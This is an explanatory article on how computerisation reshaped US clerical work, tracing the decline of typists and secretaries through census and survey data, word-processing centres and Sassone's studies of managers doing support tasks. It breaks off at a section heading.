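# Clerical and pink-collar jobs since computerisation: what happened to them and whether they came back

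## Clerical jobs in the 1970s and how to tell whether a job has come back

Clerical work is paid work that records, processes, stores, retrieves or passes on information for an organisation. Clerical workers include secretaries, bookkeepers, bank tellers, file clerks and data entry clerks. US statisticians classify most of these jobs as "office and administrative support". A pink-collar job is one held mostly by women, and here the term mainly refers to work in offices and behind counters. The two categories only partly overlap. Mail carriers count as clerical workers, although seven in eight of them were men in 1980. Travel agents and medical transcriptionists (who type up doctors' dictation) are mostly women, but US statisticians classify travel agents under sales and medical transcriptionists under health care support.

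In the United States, the number of clerical jobs grew for most of the twentieth century, and their share of employment peaked around 1980. That share has fallen since, as word processors, spreadsheets, cash machines, online booking and electronic records spread. How large the decline was, and whether any of the work came back, depends a good deal on which jobs count as clerical and what counts as coming back.

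### The office on paper

Firms once kept their information on paper, which could only be in one place at a time. *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, attributes the large number of clerks to this limitation. A manager dictated a letter to a stenographer, who took it down in shorthand, or to a recording machine. A typist typed it, using carbon paper to make copies, and retyped the page if the manager changed his mind. A messenger or mail clerk delivered the letter, and a file clerk filed the copy. The typewriter made this work faster but still needed someone to operate it. Typists and secretaries grew from under 0.5% of US employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950.

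Offices already used computers by the 1970s, and at first the machines increased the number of clerks. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, put the census figures for 1950 to 1980 on a common basis. In their figures, the number of keypunch operators, who punched data onto cards for the machines, rose from 75,000 in 1950 to 382,000 in 1980. The number of computer operators rose from 868 to 392,000. Most offices still didn't have computers on clerks' own desks. US sales of microcomputers, including those for homes, rose from 5,100 in 1975 to 2.14 million in 1984.

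Clerical jobs were growing quickly before they declined. *Occupational winners and losers*, Leon's 1982 article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, found that clerical employment rose 27% between 1972 and 1980, against 19% for all jobs. Secretaries gained 927,000 jobs, more than any other occupation. A few small clerical occupations were already shrinking, stenographers fastest of all.

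The 1980 census gives a fair picture of the clerical workforce at its height. These are some of the occupations in it, as Hunt and Hunt report them:

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Share held by women |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 3,871,000 | 98.8% |
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1,828,000 | 89.7% |
| General office clerks | 1,649,000 | 82.1% |
| Typists | 701,000 | 96.9% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 571,000 | 34.7% |
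| Bank tellers | 495,000 | 91.2% |
| Data-entry keyers | 378,000 | 92.4% |
| File clerks | 278,000 | 79.7% |
| Insurance adjusters, examiners and investigators | 164,000 | 60.2% |
| All clerical occupations | 16,851,000 | 77.1% |

Clerical work had a higher share of women than any other large occupational group. Service work came next at 59%, and women held 35% of all jobs outside clerical work. About a third of employed white women and a quarter of employed black women were clerical workers, so changes in these occupations would affect women's employment generally.

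Women's share of clerical jobs rose from just over 60% in 1950 to nearly 80% in 1980. Hunt and Hunt attribute this partly to the growing number of women looking for work and partly to faster growth in the clerical jobs that women already held. Clerical jobs were also open to beginners and people returning to work after some years away. Earlier, telephone companies had hired mostly young women as operators. Forked Lightning reports that when automatic switching removed those jobs between 1910 and 1940, the next cohorts of young women went into typing and secretarial work.

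### The long curve

Two series on office work's share of jobs both peak in 1980 but differ on how high it rose and how far it has fallen since. The newsletter Forked Lightning puts office work at 12.7% of US jobs in 1980 and 6.8% in 2022. The other series, in NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of a working paper, starts below 12% in 1950, reaches about 17% by 1980 and is back at its 1950s level by 2019. Office work's share has fallen by nearly half from its peak in the newsletter's figures, and by somewhat less than a third in the NBER's.

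Most of the disagreement is over which jobs to count. The newsletter's series covers three groups: clerks who handle accounts, payroll and customers' paperwork; typists, secretaries and administrative assistants; and back-office workers such as proofreaders, data-entry keyers and general office clerks. The 17% series appears to cover the whole official category, which also includes dispatchers, shipping clerks, mail carriers and teachers' aides. The census counted 16.85 million clerical workers in 1980, which is 17.3% of the 97.6 million people at work. The Upjohn Institute, a labour research body, put the same broad category at about 13% of employment around 2019.

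A still higher figure in circulation, one job in five, is based on the 1970 census definitions, which counted cashiers as clerical workers. The 1980 census moved 1.65 million of them to sales. Hunt and Hunt's total for 1980 is therefore 19.1 million clerical workers under the 1970 definitions or 16.9 million under the 1980 ones.

Subtracting the narrow series from the broad one gives only a rough estimate, since different people built them. By that estimate, clerical jobs outside the newsletter's three groups made up roughly 4% of employment in 1980 and roughly 5% around 2020. If that is approximately right, the whole decline was in typing, filing, data entry and bookkeeping jobs, and not among dispatchers and shipping clerks.

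An occupation's employment share is its jobs as a percentage of all jobs, and it can fall while the number of jobs rises. At a 12% share, a country needs 140 million people at work to have as many clerks as the United States had in 1980. The United States had more than 140 million people at work by 2019, so the broad category may have lost a great deal of share without losing any jobs. At a 6.8% share, the narrow group would need about 182 million people at work to match its 1980 numbers, and the country has never had that many.

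### Miscounting clerks

For a single occupation the figures are shakier, and some of the errors are large enough to create or hide a recovery.

Job titles change more readily than the work does. If a firm renames its typists administrative assistants, the census records fewer typists even though the same people are still typing. The census did not list "secretary" as an occupation until 1940, and before 1910 it classed all office workers as "clerks and copyists". Managers also give grander titles instead of raises, which can move a job out of the clerical category.

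Statisticians change the categories too. When word-processor operators first appeared, the US government counted them as typists. In 1982 its household survey, the Current Population Survey, began counting them with keypunch operators instead. That year the number of typists fell from 1,031,000 to 942,000, and the number of keypunch operators rose from 248,000 to 364,000. A reader who missed the footnote would think that typing jobs had suddenly declined and that keypunching, a dying trade, was recovering.

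Job counts also depend on who answers the questions. People describing their own work in household surveys tend to overstate their job titles, so these surveys show a higher ratio of accountants to bookkeepers than employers report. Household surveys may also miss second jobs. Two people who each work half a week count as two jobs, so a shift to part-time work looks like job growth.

Even two household counts can conflict. Hunt and Hunt report figures from both the census and the Current Population Survey using 1970 definitions. The census shows the number of typists falling 23% in the 1970s, to 800,000, while the survey shows it flat at a little over a million over most of the decade. The date at which typists began to disappear therefore depends on which source is used. It is sensible to give more weight to large changes that last for years, and to check for changes in neighbouring job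 titles before calling anything a loss or a comeback.

### Which tasks computers take

A job is a bundle of tasks, such as typing letters and reconciling accounts. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, whereas a skill is a capability the worker has. The most influential explanation of how computers affected clerks is based on tasks.

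Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They expect computers to replace people on a large scale in routine tasks such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, for which their example is the bank teller. Diagnosing illness, legal writing, persuading and managing are nonroutine, because nobody can write down all the rules for them. They expect computers to make people more valuable in these tasks, since cheap and plentiful information improves the work of those who interpret it. They also counted driving a truck through traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine, though people may find such tasks easy or dull. Both classifications reflect what programmers could do in 2003, which has expanded since.

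Their model fits in one equation. Let *R* be routine work done by people, *C* the work of computers and *N* nonroutine work. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The formula adds together the routine work done by people and by computers, so either can replace the other. An employer will pay a person no more for a unit of routine work than the same work costs by computer, and when computing gets 10% cheaper, the pay for that unit falls 10%. Workers who could do either kind of task move to nonroutine work, where relative pay has risen. The economy ends up using more routine work than before, and computers supply all of the increase. A country can therefore keep far more records than it did in 1975 while employing fewer clerks to keep them.

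The prediction for a clerical job depends on its mix of tasks. A job that consists almost entirely of keying or posting figures should almost disappear. A mixed job should survive, but lose its routine tasks and expand its other duties. One task that gains value in the model is dealing with discrepancies, the exceptions that software cannot process by rule and passes to a person.

The evidence that computers reduced routine work is good but has some weaknesses. Autor and colleagues matched government examiners' ratings of what each occupation involved to employment from 1960 to 1998, using a scale on which the average worker of 1960 scores 50. Between 1980 and 1998, women's score for routine mental work fell from 54.8 to 41.6, while men's fell only from 50.0 to 46.6. The industries that adopted computers fastest cut routine work most in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s, as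 one would expect if computers were the cause. But the examiners' ratings were coarse, and when Autor and colleagues used a broader measure of routine mental work, the link with computers was statistically significant only for the 1990s.

They also found that much of the change happened inside occupations whose names stayed the same. Later evidence supports this. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, the paper behind the 17% series, studied some eight million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm began asking its office staff for new software skills, it also asked for more education and listed a wider range of duties. The advertisements still included the traditional office tasks, which the routine-task account might lead one to expect firms to drop. Firms seem to have added new duties to the old ones, at least in the jobs they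 still advertised.

The 2003 model leaves out two places a clerk's work can go. It can go to employees or contractors in another country, which is called offshoring. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) covers the division of tasks between domestic and foreign workers as well as between workers and machines. The work can also pass to the person who wanted it done. A manager who types her own email, or a traveller who books his own flight, does part of what a clerk used to do, and software does the rest. No occupational survey counts this transfer to users, so it is easy to miss.

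### Three meanings of "return"

"Did the jobs come back?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

A job has come back if employment in the same occupation recovers towards its earlier number or share, whereas a task has come back if people are again paid to do the work, perhaps under a new title, for another employer or in another country. The work can continue even if the job does not return, as happened with stenography. By Hunt and Hunt's figures, the number of stenographers fell from 429,000 in 1950 to 92,000 in 1980, and the occupation never recovered. Yet dictation appears to have grown over those years. Executives spoke into machines, and secretaries and transcription-machine operators were paid to type up the recordings.

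Whether the workers recovered is a separate question from whether the job or the task came back. An occupation can shrink without dismissals if employers don't replace people who leave. Employers can also bring a task back in another city, at lower pay, without helping the woman who used to do it.

The questions about job and task apply to each of eight occupations in turn: typists, secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, insurance and cheque-processing clerks, data-entry keyers, travel agents and medical transcriptionists. Answering the question about the workers requires different evidence, namely records that follow people after they leave an occupation.

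## Typists: from word-processing centres to everyone typing

A typist turned somebody else's words into clean copy. The US government's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* define the job as typing letters, reports and forms "from rough draft, corrected copy, or voice recording". The definition excludes secretaries, data-entry keyers, court reporters and medical transcriptionists, who have their own categories. For about twenty years, new office machines made typists faster. Then the machines made it easy for authors to type their own documents, and most offices stopped needing typists.

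### From magnetic tape to email

IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter of 1964, the MT/ST, removed much of the retyping that changes and mistakes had caused. It recorded the typist's keystrokes on a cassette that held 28,000 characters. She corrected mistakes by backspacing and typing over them, which left a mess on the paper but a correct version on the tape. She then put in a clean sheet, and the machine typed the corrected text at about 175 words a minute. History of Information's *IBM's MT/ST Begins "Word Processing" to Help with the Paperwork Explosion* adds that offices could store text on tape and reprint it as often as they liked, so nobody had to retype the standard paragraphs of a form letter.

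The typist still had to key everything once, and late changes were still a nuisance. To insert a sentence into a finished document, she might have to link two machines and copy one tape onto another up to the point of the change. Operators needed several months of practice to become fully productive. In 1972 the machine cost $7,875.

Dedicated word processors, small computers sold only for handling text, let typists fix errors and move text around before printing. The start-up Lexitron sold one with a screen in 1972. The next year another start-up, Vydec, released a machine for about $18,000 that displayed a full page and stored documents on floppy disks. On the system Wang Laboratories launched in 1976, a typist could edit one document while another printed. She still had to read the author's handwriting or listen to his recording, type the words once and check the result.

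The personal computer did little more for the typist than the dedicated word processor had, and at first it did less. A standard Apple II, which went on sale in 1977, showed 40 characters to a line and had no lowercase letters. In a comparison of 14 systems in late 1981, three of the top four were still dedicated machines, and some of the most popular personal computer programs later in the decade closely imitated them. The dedicated machines in the 1981 comparison cost between $6,000 and $16,000, and comparable personal computers were cheaper. A personal computer could also run a spreadsheet, which gave firms a reason to buy one for the person who composed the letters.

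Email spread through offices in the mid-1990s and removed the steps that came after typing, such as printing, copying, addressing envelopes and taking letters to the post. The change was slow, and during the 1990s people often wrote a document on a computer, printed it and faxed it to someone who scanned it into another computer. Email did not reduce the amount of typing, but senders usually did it themselves.

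### The centres

When the phrase "word processing" reached American offices in 1970, it referred to a way of organising typists. IBM's typewriter division promoted it as a counterpart to "data processing", the business of its more prestigious computer division. A firm that adopted the idea moved typing from its secretaries to a central department with automatic typewriters. Managers dictated over the telephone to recording machines, and operators they might never meet typed up the recordings. The remaining secretaries became "administrative support" and handled the telephones, files and mail. Office-efficiency experts had recommended much the same arrangement in the 1920s, with messenger boys carrying wax recording cylinders to a typing pool.

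Advocates of the centres considered the ordinary secretary wasteful. Walter Kleinschrod edited *Administrative Management*, the trade magazine that did most to publicise the centres. He cited findings that a secretary might spend only 2% of her time taking dictation and 19% typing and proofreading, and suggested that a properly supervised centre might produce "a speedup from 500 to 1000 percent". These claims do not fit together well, because if typing and dictation took about a fifth of a secretary's day, even instant typing would free only that fifth, and the firm would still need somebody for the rest.

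Vendors and a friendly press promised that women would benefit too, with operators earning more for a specialised skill and secretaries escaping the drudgery of typing. In October 1971 the *Chicago Tribune*, relying heavily on IBM managers, presented word-processing centres as women's liberation in the office.

IBM also helped customers plan word-processing centres. In January 1974, IBM staff and employees of Coast Federal Savings, a California savings institution with some 700 employees and 35 branches, surveyed its paperwork and recommended a centre, according to EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter for data-processing managers. The following month's EDP Analyzer (1977) described a centre of nine people at the Federal Aviation Administration. Six handled the correspondence. The other three, a third of the staff, were a supervisor, an editor who proofread all the work, and an analyst who surveyed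 each division's paperwork and helped organise its administrative support secretaries.

In 1972 a word-processor operator in Evanston, Illinois, who signed herself D.W., gave a less cheerful account in a letter to the magazine *Business Automation*. She and her colleagues worked on noisy machines, facing a wall, for the lowest pay in the office, and other staff treated them as part of the equipment. Two-thirds of the word-processing staff had left within a year. She also expected the machines to encourage endless rewriting, and her forecast proved more accurate than most professional ones. This is one letter from one office, but it contradicts the vendors' claims about pay, turnover and status.

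By about 1980 workers had organised their complaints, mainly through 9to5, an association of women office workers whose national body was then called Working Women. *Race Against Time* (Gregory and Nussbaum, 1982), the journal version of a Working Women report, highlighted IBM's stated aim of automating whole office procedures rather than just mechanising tasks. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*, which summarised the report, quoted an IBM vice president, William Laughlin, as saying that people "will adapt nicely to office systems if their arms are broken".

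The critics objected mainly to monotony and surveillance. Facing South's *A Litany of Hazards* (1981) described pools of operators who each repeated one task, such as keypunching, word processing or electronic filing, while the equipment logged their output, errors and breaks. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Sweat Shop Abuses in the High-Tech Age* reported that supervisors used computers to count keystrokes on word processors, and that some employers logged visits to the toilet. Researchers interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (1991) also worried about isolation, because clerks who spent the day at a screen lost the conversation and movement that help people cope with stress. People separately disputed whether such work required less skill, and insurance offices provide better evidence on that.

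The critics' claims about working conditions were better supported than their claims about job numbers. Facing South called the personal secretary a vanishing species in large corporations, yet secretaries had gained more jobs in the 1970s than any other US occupation, so most firms evidently kept them. Word-processing equipment was also less common than the publicity suggested. In 1976 IBM was leasing out about 150,000 magnetic-tape and magnetic-card typewriters, an estimated 80% of the market, when the country had roughly a million typists and more than three million secretaries.

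### Why the centres closed

Well before the personal computer, the centres often produced disappointing results, especially where documents were complex or unusual. One consultant described an organisation that removed every typewriter from its floors over a weekend so that staff would have to use the new centre. In 1975 an IBM vice president admitted to *Business Week* that the company had pushed centres on firms they might not suit, and that some secretaries should keep their typewriters.

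Firms nevertheless kept their centres for another decade or so, mainly because the machines were expensive. A machine that cost $10,000 or more had to be in use all day to pay for itself, and no single secretary had that much typing. Once capable machines became cheap, firms no longer had this reason to centralise typing. During the 1980s they put personal computers on secretaries' desks and then, increasingly, on those of managers and professionals, and typing moved back out of the centres.

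Some centres survived in a different form. Karen Nussbaum, the executive director of 9to5, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1989 that law firms had moved secretaries into word-processing clusters in the 1970s and had since reassigned them to lawyers, but were also running word-processing pools all night. Law firms had been the keenest buyers of word processors because they revise long documents to deadlines and charge high hourly rates. Nussbaum thought the technology had split the secretary's job in two, so that fewer people did the administrative part and many more did the routine part. The employment figures don't support her if the routine part means typing.

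### From a million jobs to forty thousand

No single series runs from 1970 to the present, so the table below joins several. Its figures up to 1982 come from Hunt and Hunt, and the employers' count for 2000 comes from the estimates quoted at the start of this section. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* gives yearly household survey figures from 2000 but leaves out part-timers and the self-employed. The latest count of all jobs is in the Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, updated in August 2026.

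| Year | Typists and word processors | Type of count |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,042,000 | Census |
| 1980 | 800,000 | Census, 1970 definitions |
| 1980 | 1,043,000 | Household survey |
| 1982 | 942,000 | Household survey |
| 2000 | 257,000 | Employers' survey |
| 2000 | 282,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
| 2002 | 257,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
| 2012 | 90,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
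| 2021 | 23,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
| 2025 | 48,000 | Household survey, full-time employees |
| 2025 | 40,400 | All jobs, official projections |

The occupation lost roughly three-quarters of its jobs between 1982 and 2000, and by 2025 it had lost about 96% of its 1970 total. Most of the jobs had gone before 2000, in the years when computers reached ordinary desks. The census and the household survey disagree, and word-processor operators were reclassified in 1982, but neither affects the main result. The remaining typists were still nearly all women, who held 268,000 of the 282,000 full-time jobs in 2000, according to the companion table for women in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series.

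Forecasters expected the decline but underestimated its speed. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Fading Traditions* listed typists and word processors among the ten fastest-shrinking jobs, with an expected fall of 33% by 2005. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10* projected that typists would lose 57,000 jobs over the decade. The number of typists in the full-time series fell by 168,000, nearly three times the projected loss.

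The next official projection, in *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12*, was for a steeper decline, but it was still too optimistic. It projected that typists and word processors would fall from 241,000 jobs in 2002 to 148,000 in 2012, a drop of 39% and the third-largest loss of jobs on the list, after farmers and sewing-machine operators. The number of full-time typists fell 65% over those ten years, and was below 148,000 by 2008. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the projection also covered part-time work. But the projection would have been right only if there were about 58,000 part-time and self-employed typists in 2012 alongside 90,000 full-time ones. That seems unlikely, because the full-time count for 2002 was already higher than the projection's count of all jobs that year.

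An earlier dispute was about how much faster word processors made typists. As Hunt and Hunt recounted in 1986, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had assumed that the machines would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500%. Hunt and Hunt traced that figure to a short, unsigned trade-journal article and thought it far too high. They also argued that easier redrafting could create more typing than the machines saved. They were probably right about productivity, but typists' jobs disappeared anyway because the people who wrote documents began typing them themselves.

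The full-time series has risen since 2021, from 23,000 to 48,000. This is the only hint of a comeback in the figures, and it is weak. The series comes from a sample survey and is erratic for an occupation this small. It jumped from 56,000 to 80,000 in 2017 and was back at 53,000 a year later. A rise over four years is less likely to be noise than a jump in one, but even if all of it is real, it restores about a tenth of the full-time jobs lost between 2000 and 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not expect the rise to last and projects 26,500 jobs in 2035, a fall of 34% and the steepest percentage decline of any occupation it lists.

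### Where the typing went

Managers took up keyboards gradually. Farmer (1984), in *Office Systems*, a report for the consultancy Butler Cox, drew on interviews at 25 organisations in the United States and Europe that were ahead of most in using office computers. Secretaries adapted well when the machines helped with their traditional work, and professionals and middle managers were the main users of personal microcomputers. Executives were normally the last to use the general office systems. Farmer expected large organisations to have one terminal for every two office staff by about 1990. He put Britain about a year behind the United States, and the rest of Europe a year behind Britain.

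The reluctance was partly about status. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, notes that male executives had regarded typing as beneath them, a job for the women in the pool. The Irish Times' *Memo to AI* (2026) says the desktop computer broke the association between typing and women's work. By 1997 the Los Angeles Times was describing young executives who typed their own letters, and quoting a policy researcher, Joel Kotkin, who thought having a secretary marked a person as a dinosaur.

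According to Hua, about half of US workers use a computer keyboard as their main work instrument, up from 25% in 1984. The studies cited for this date from 1998 and 2003, so the higher figure probably describes the years around 2000 rather than the present. Even the 1984 share is much larger than that of typists, who made up about 1% of American workers in 1980. Not all of this keyboard use replaced typists' work, since it includes bookkeepers entering figures and clerks looking up accounts.

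Office workers as a whole probably type more than they did in 1975, though nobody appears to have counted keystrokes across the economy. Hua cites a 2012 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that email takes about 28% of a knowledge worker's hours, though that must include reading it. As D.W. predicted, people redraft more now that it is so much easier. It is unclear how much firms saved, because an hour of a manager's typing costs more than an hour of a typist's.

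Typists' jobs did not come back, and employers did not start hiring typists in large numbers under another title. Machines eliminated the retyping of unchanged pages, but each text still had to be typed a first time, and that work passed to its author. People employed as managers, lawyers or engineers now do most of the typing, though few of their job descriptions mention it. Some people still earn a living by typing what others have written or dictated, for example in law firms' night pools and in medical transcription.

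## Secretaries: the work that managers took over

Typists lost their jobs when people began typing their own documents, but secretaries, who had a dozen tasks rather than one main one, kept theirs longer. The 1980 census counted 3.87 million secretaries. In 2004 about 3.5 million Americans were secretaries or administrative assistants, the newer title for much the same job, and by 2024 the number had fallen to 2.1 million, according to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an Associated Press report that uses the government's household survey. The occupation therefore lost about a tenth of its jobs between 1980 and 2004, while typists' jobs were disappearing, and then 40% over the next two decades.

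The 1980 and 2004 figures aren't exactly comparable, because the later count includes administrative assistants, some of whom the 1980 census would have counted as typists or general clerks. Secretarial work in the older sense therefore probably shrank faster before 2004 than the totals suggest. The fall since 2004 is too large for changes in job titles to explain, though some assistants are doubtless now counted as "coordinators" or "office managers". Secretaries fell from 4% of all jobs in 1980 to 1.5% or less. Forked Lightning, which counts typists with secretaries, puts the share back at its 1920 level.

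### The job before desktop computers

When people did every step of sending a memo by hand, organisations that handled a lot of information needed a lot of clerks. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* reports that in the mid-1960s, as NASA prepared for the Apollo missions, 15% to 18% of its civil service staff worked in clerical and administrative support.

Besides handling paper, a secretary answered the telephone, kept the diary, booked travel and dealt with expenses for particular people. Mary Murphree studied secretaries in the mid-1980s for the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987), a collection of papers on technology and women's work. She found that the same new equipment could make a secretary's work more challenging or less, and that a critical factor was how many bosses she served. In nearly all cases the equipment did little to change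 the office tradition in which a secretary's position depended on her boss and men and women had different roles.

### Where each task went

Secretaries lost these tasks one at a time over about forty years, and to quite different products.

| Task | Around 1980 | Software or equipment | Who usually does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Paper copies in cabinets | Shared drives and searchable folders | Whoever wrote the document saves it |
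| Diary | A paper book, and calls to other secretaries | Shared calendars such as Microsoft Outlook and Google Calendar | Each employee, or an assistant for senior executives |
| Telephone | The secretary answered and took messages | Voicemail, call forwarding, mobile phones and email | The person called |
| Travel | The secretary rang a travel agent | Booking sites such as Expedia | The traveller |
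| Expenses | The secretary gathered receipts and filled in a form | Expense programs such as Concur | Whoever spent the money |
| Meeting notes | Shorthand, then typing | AI tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT | Software, with someone to check it |

Only filing came close to disappearing, because a computer can find a document by keyword, date or folder. By 1989, The Christian Science Monitor was describing office phones that dialled stored numbers, forwarded calls and recorded messages. These features removed some of the telephone work and left the rest to the phone's user. A million businesses had fax machines, up from 50,000 six years earlier, according to the same article. Faxing a document saved a trip to the mail room, but someone still had to stand at the machine.

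Managers took over most of the work of keeping their diaries, booking their travel and claiming their expenses. Someone still has to spend time booking flights and photographing and categorising receipts. By 2015 executives often answered their own phones, wrote their own letters and made and collated their own copies, according to The New Republic's *The Slow Death of the Secretary*. Meacheam's *Going thin on top* (2012) dates the change for senior managers to the early 1990s, when organisations removed layers of management and personal assistants became rare. He argues that these managers now do typing and filing that achieves little, and that their private lives suffer as a result.

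Assistants who kept their jobs served more people. In surveys of members of the International Association of Administrative Professionals, the share working for one or two executives fell from more than half in 2005 to under 46% in 2015, while the share working for between five and ten rose from 11% to 15%. Joyce Dotson, whom The New Republic interviewed after her employer laid her off, had once worked for a single vice-president and ended up supporting a vice-president and about four directors. The association's members are probably more committed to the work than most assistants. The shift is also too small to account for a 40% fall in jobs, so many managers who shared an assistant must have ended up with none.

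### Medical, legal, executive and other secretaries

US statisticians divide secretaries into four groups: medical secretaries, legal secretaries, executive secretaries and assistants, and everybody else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects only medical secretaries to grow in number, by 4% by 2034, while the other three groups keep shrinking. One reason is that health care is expanding. Another may be that much of a medical secretary's work comes from patients, who need appointments and have insurance forms, and a better calendar doesn't reduce the number of patients. Like managers, though, doctors have taken over plenty of clerical work, mainly their own notes. Growth of 4% over a decade is also small, and the Bureau's earlier projections for typists proved much too hopeful.

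Law firms have reduced their number of secretaries without eliminating the job. Consultants had long recommended one secretary for every three lawyers, but most firms had more secretaries than that until the recession that began in 2007. ABA Journal's *Downturn Could Make Recommended Legal Staffing Ratios a Reality* reported at least 300 layoffs of law-firm staff in one month, including 115 at Reed Smith and 90 at White & Case. Some firms then cut further than consultants had recommended. ABA Journal's *After Layoffs, Some Law Firms Have 1 Staffer for Every 4 Lawyers* describes junior lawyers taking on research and other tasks that paralegals and law librarians used to do.

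Sharing also changed how lawyers asked for help. In May 2015 the New York office of Proskauer Rose stopped assigning secretaries to individual lawyers and grouped all the secretaries on each floor into one team, with a common email address and telephone number. Above the Law's *Nationwide Layoff Watch* (2015), which printed the memo, reported 29 lost jobs in its headline and attributed them to "technological changes". Firms also had management reasons for teams. Legal Times (2003) had pointed out that a legal secretary formally answered to a secretarial manager but in practice to her lawyers, so nobody balanced the workload, and that lawyers hated writing honest appraisals of bad work. It added that some lawyers no longer needed help with typing, filing and messages, but wanted it with presentations and data analysis.

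Executive assistants are the secretaries who still work for one or two bosses. Only high-level executives now have an assistant to themselves, according to Forked Lightning. General secretaries, who worked for departments or middle managers, had neither a medical secretary's steady flow of patients nor a chief executive to keep them on. Middle managers were also among the first people to have computers on their desks.

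### Sassone's twenty offices

It seems odd for a firm to dismiss a secretary and have a manager do her work if the manager earns two or three times as much. Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came across this puzzle by accident. In 1985 he began measuring how much money office computer systems saved, and in 1992 he published twenty case studies of departments in five large US corporations. The most accessible account is *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* by Cal Newport. Newport is a computer scientist who writes books in praise of undisturbed concentration, so he was receptive to Sassone's work.

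Sassone called his method work value analysis. He recorded how much time people spent on each kind of work and what level of skill it required. He could then compare the level of a task with the level and pay of the person doing it. He found that managers and professionals spent a surprising amount of time on tasks that junior staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior professionals spent more than a day a week preparing presentation charts. At a large bank, corporate bankers spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

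The Christian Science Monitor's *ARE MANAGERS MANAGING?* (1990) reports on the research, which covered 1,563 employees over five years. Middle managers spent about a quarter of their time managing and roughly a third on support tasks and activities that produced nothing. Sassone's explanation was that firms cut support staff whenever business was bad and that personal computers had replaced secretaries.

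He estimated the cost of this by comparing a typical department with one in which people mostly did work at their own level. The typical department could save over 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer managers and professionals and more support staff. (These figures imply an average cost of a little under $50,000 per employee.) Hiring support staff saves money only if the department then needs fewer managers.

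An invented example shows why that condition matters. Ten managers each cost $80 an hour and work 40 hours a week, including ten hours on bookings, expenses, filing and slides. An assistant costs $32 an hour, which is roughly the median US pay of $47,460 a year that Savage reports, plus 40% for benefits and office space.

| Arrangement | Managers | Assistants | Weekly cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
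| Managers do everything | 10 | 0 | $32,000 | |
| Assistants take over the 100 hours; the firm keeps only the managers it needs | 7.5 | 2.5 | $27,200 | −15% |
| The same, but each hour handed over costs a manager 20 minutes of explaining and checking | 8.3 | 2.5 | $29,900 | −7% |
| Assistants take over the 100 hours; all the managers stay | 10 | 2.5 | $35,200 | +10% |

The second row matches Sassone's estimate because the numbers were chosen to match it. The last two rows show that explaining and checking removes over half the saving, and that the firm's costs go up if no manager leaves. In return, the firm gets 100 more hours of management a week, which may be worth a great deal but won't appear as a saving in any budget.

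The example also shows why firms share assistants. If each manager has ten hours of support work a week, it takes four managers to keep one assistant busy. Some law firms ended up at about that ratio.

### Was he right?

Sassone's basic observation is believable, but his estimate of a 15% saving deserves less confidence. Five large corporations can't represent all American offices, and small firms, which have less work to share out, might be quite different. He calculated the saving by comparing departments, not by measuring what happened when a firm hired more assistants. He also assumed that managers relieved of their expense forms would spend the time managing.

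Computers were not the only reason managers took on clerical work. In the early 1980s, before most managers had a computer, consultants were already complaining that professionals wasted a quarter of their time, partly because they lacked clerical help.

A bigger problem is that Sassone measured offices before email, shared calendars and online booking, when support tasks took longer. In the example above, 24 minutes of a manager's time costs as much as an hour of an assistant's. If an assistant needs 40 minutes to arrange a trip, that costs $21. If a website lets the manager do it in 15 minutes, that costs $20, and she doesn't have to explain her preferences to anyone. For a simple trip, then, the firm may lose nothing by leaving it to the manager. It still loses on jobs that software has not made much quicker, such as arranging a week of meetings in three cities when people keep changing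 their plans.

Recent surveys suggest that managers' use of time has not improved. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 10,000 business and personnel leaders in 93 countries, managers spent nearly 40% of their day on last-minute problems and administrative tasks, and 15% on planning (Fortune, 2025). In a McKinsey survey (Fortune, 2023), they spent about 28% of their time managing people, close to Sassone's figure of a quarter. The definitions differ, though, and assistants can't take over most last-minute problems. The surveys are evidence that the complaint persists, but they don't show how many assistants a firm should hire.

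The last row of the table partly explains why firms didn't act on the finding. A firm that hires assistants pays for them at once, but recovers the money only if it then cuts managers, who are usually the people making the decision. If it cuts assistants, the saving shows up in the next quarter, while the lost time is spread in minutes over everybody's week, where accountants don't look for it. This makes assistants easy to cut in a recession, which Sassone had seen firms do repeatedly.

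Some employers do try to estimate the value of the time assistants save. Executive Support Magazine (2026) quotes an unnamed personnel executive at a large US company who calculated that assistants would save it $88,600 a week if they freed one hour a day for each junior manager. At $50 an hour, that would mean about 350 managers. The estimate appears in the assistants' own trade magazine, and like Sassone's, it assumes that every freed hour is worth the manager's hourly pay.

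### What employers asked of the rest

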